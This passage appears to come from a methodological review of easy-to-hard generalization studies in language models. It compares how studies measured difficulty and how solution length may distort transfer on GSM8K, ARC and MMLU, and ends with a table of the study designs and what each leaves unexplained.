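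The two groups also defined "hard" differently. An 8th-grade science question can fall into the easiest IRT bin, and one of the hardest ARC questions for models was written for 3rd grade. A test set that is hard by school grade therefore contains many questions that are easy for models, so good transfer to it is less impressive than good transfer to the hardest IRT bin. This difference would remain even if all the questions were the same length.

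Kordi and colleagues recommend training data that covers a range of difficulties, and a mixture also generally did best in the distillation experiments by Li and colleagues. Those experiments used no fixed demonstrations, so demonstration length can't be the whole reason mixtures do well.

### When length hides transfer, and when it is all that was tested

On GSM8K, length may have made transfer look weaker than it was. Suppose that, in the example with an SGR of 17/21, 3 of the 4 points by which hard examples beat easy ones came from the hard examples' longer solutions. With solutions of equal length, hard examples would give 25% instead of 28%, and SGR would rise from 81% to 17/18, or 94%.

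The opposite mistake is to count transfer between lengths as transfer between difficulties. Hase and colleagues also split ARC and MMLU by question length in words and by answer length in characters, and SGR stayed high. But on MMLU, questions with longer answers weren't harder for the model, so a high SGR for that split shows only that examples with short answers help on questions with long answers.

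Length splits are more informative on ARC, where accuracy fell as either measure increased. But the model wrote no solutions on ARC, so the experiment tested transfer to longer text, not longer reasoning. Hase and colleagues ran no other splits on GSM8K because generating the solutions took too much compute.

A better test on GSM8K would vary difficulty and the number of steps separately. To measure transfer across difficulty at a fixed solution length, researchers could train on four-step problems with low IRT difficulty and test on four-step problems with high IRT difficulty. To measure transfer across length, they could train on two-step problems and test on six-step problems of similar IRT difficulty. The 1,319 problems that Kordi and colleagues scored may include too few suitable ones, in which case researchers would need to score part of the larger training set too.

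The table compares the designs and lists the main question that each leaves open.

| Study and data | Difficulty measure | Output format | Token cap | Demonstrations | What remains unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hase and colleagues: ARC, MMLU | Mainly school grade | Choice among options, no reasoning | Not needed | Questions with answers, no working | Whether transfer really weakens over larger gaps in grade |
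| Hase and colleagues: StrategyQA | Number of facts | Reasoning, then yes or no | 100 tokens | 1–2 facts or 4–5 facts | Whether SGR is below 100% at all |
| Hase and colleagues: GSM8K | Number of steps | Worked solution | 300 tokens | 2–3 steps or 6–11 steps | Whether longer easy demonstrations would close the gap |
| Sun and colleagues: solvers | MATH level | Worked solution | 768–1,024 tokens for training text | Model-written solutions | Why accuracy on levels 4–5 stays low after every kind of training |
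| Sun and colleagues: reward models for MATH | MATH level | Scores for steps or whole solutions | 768–1,024 tokens for training text | Labelled solutions to levels 1–3 | Whether the judges would work on much longer solutions |
| Kordi and colleagues: GSM8K, MATH | IRT | Worked solution | 256 tokens | Worked solutions, length by bin not reported | How much the cap and the source of the solutions changed the gains |
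| Kordi and colleagues: ARC, BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | IRT | Mostly multiple choice | 256 tokens for any generated text | Apparently a letter or a few words | Why gains fade with distance when the responses are equally short |
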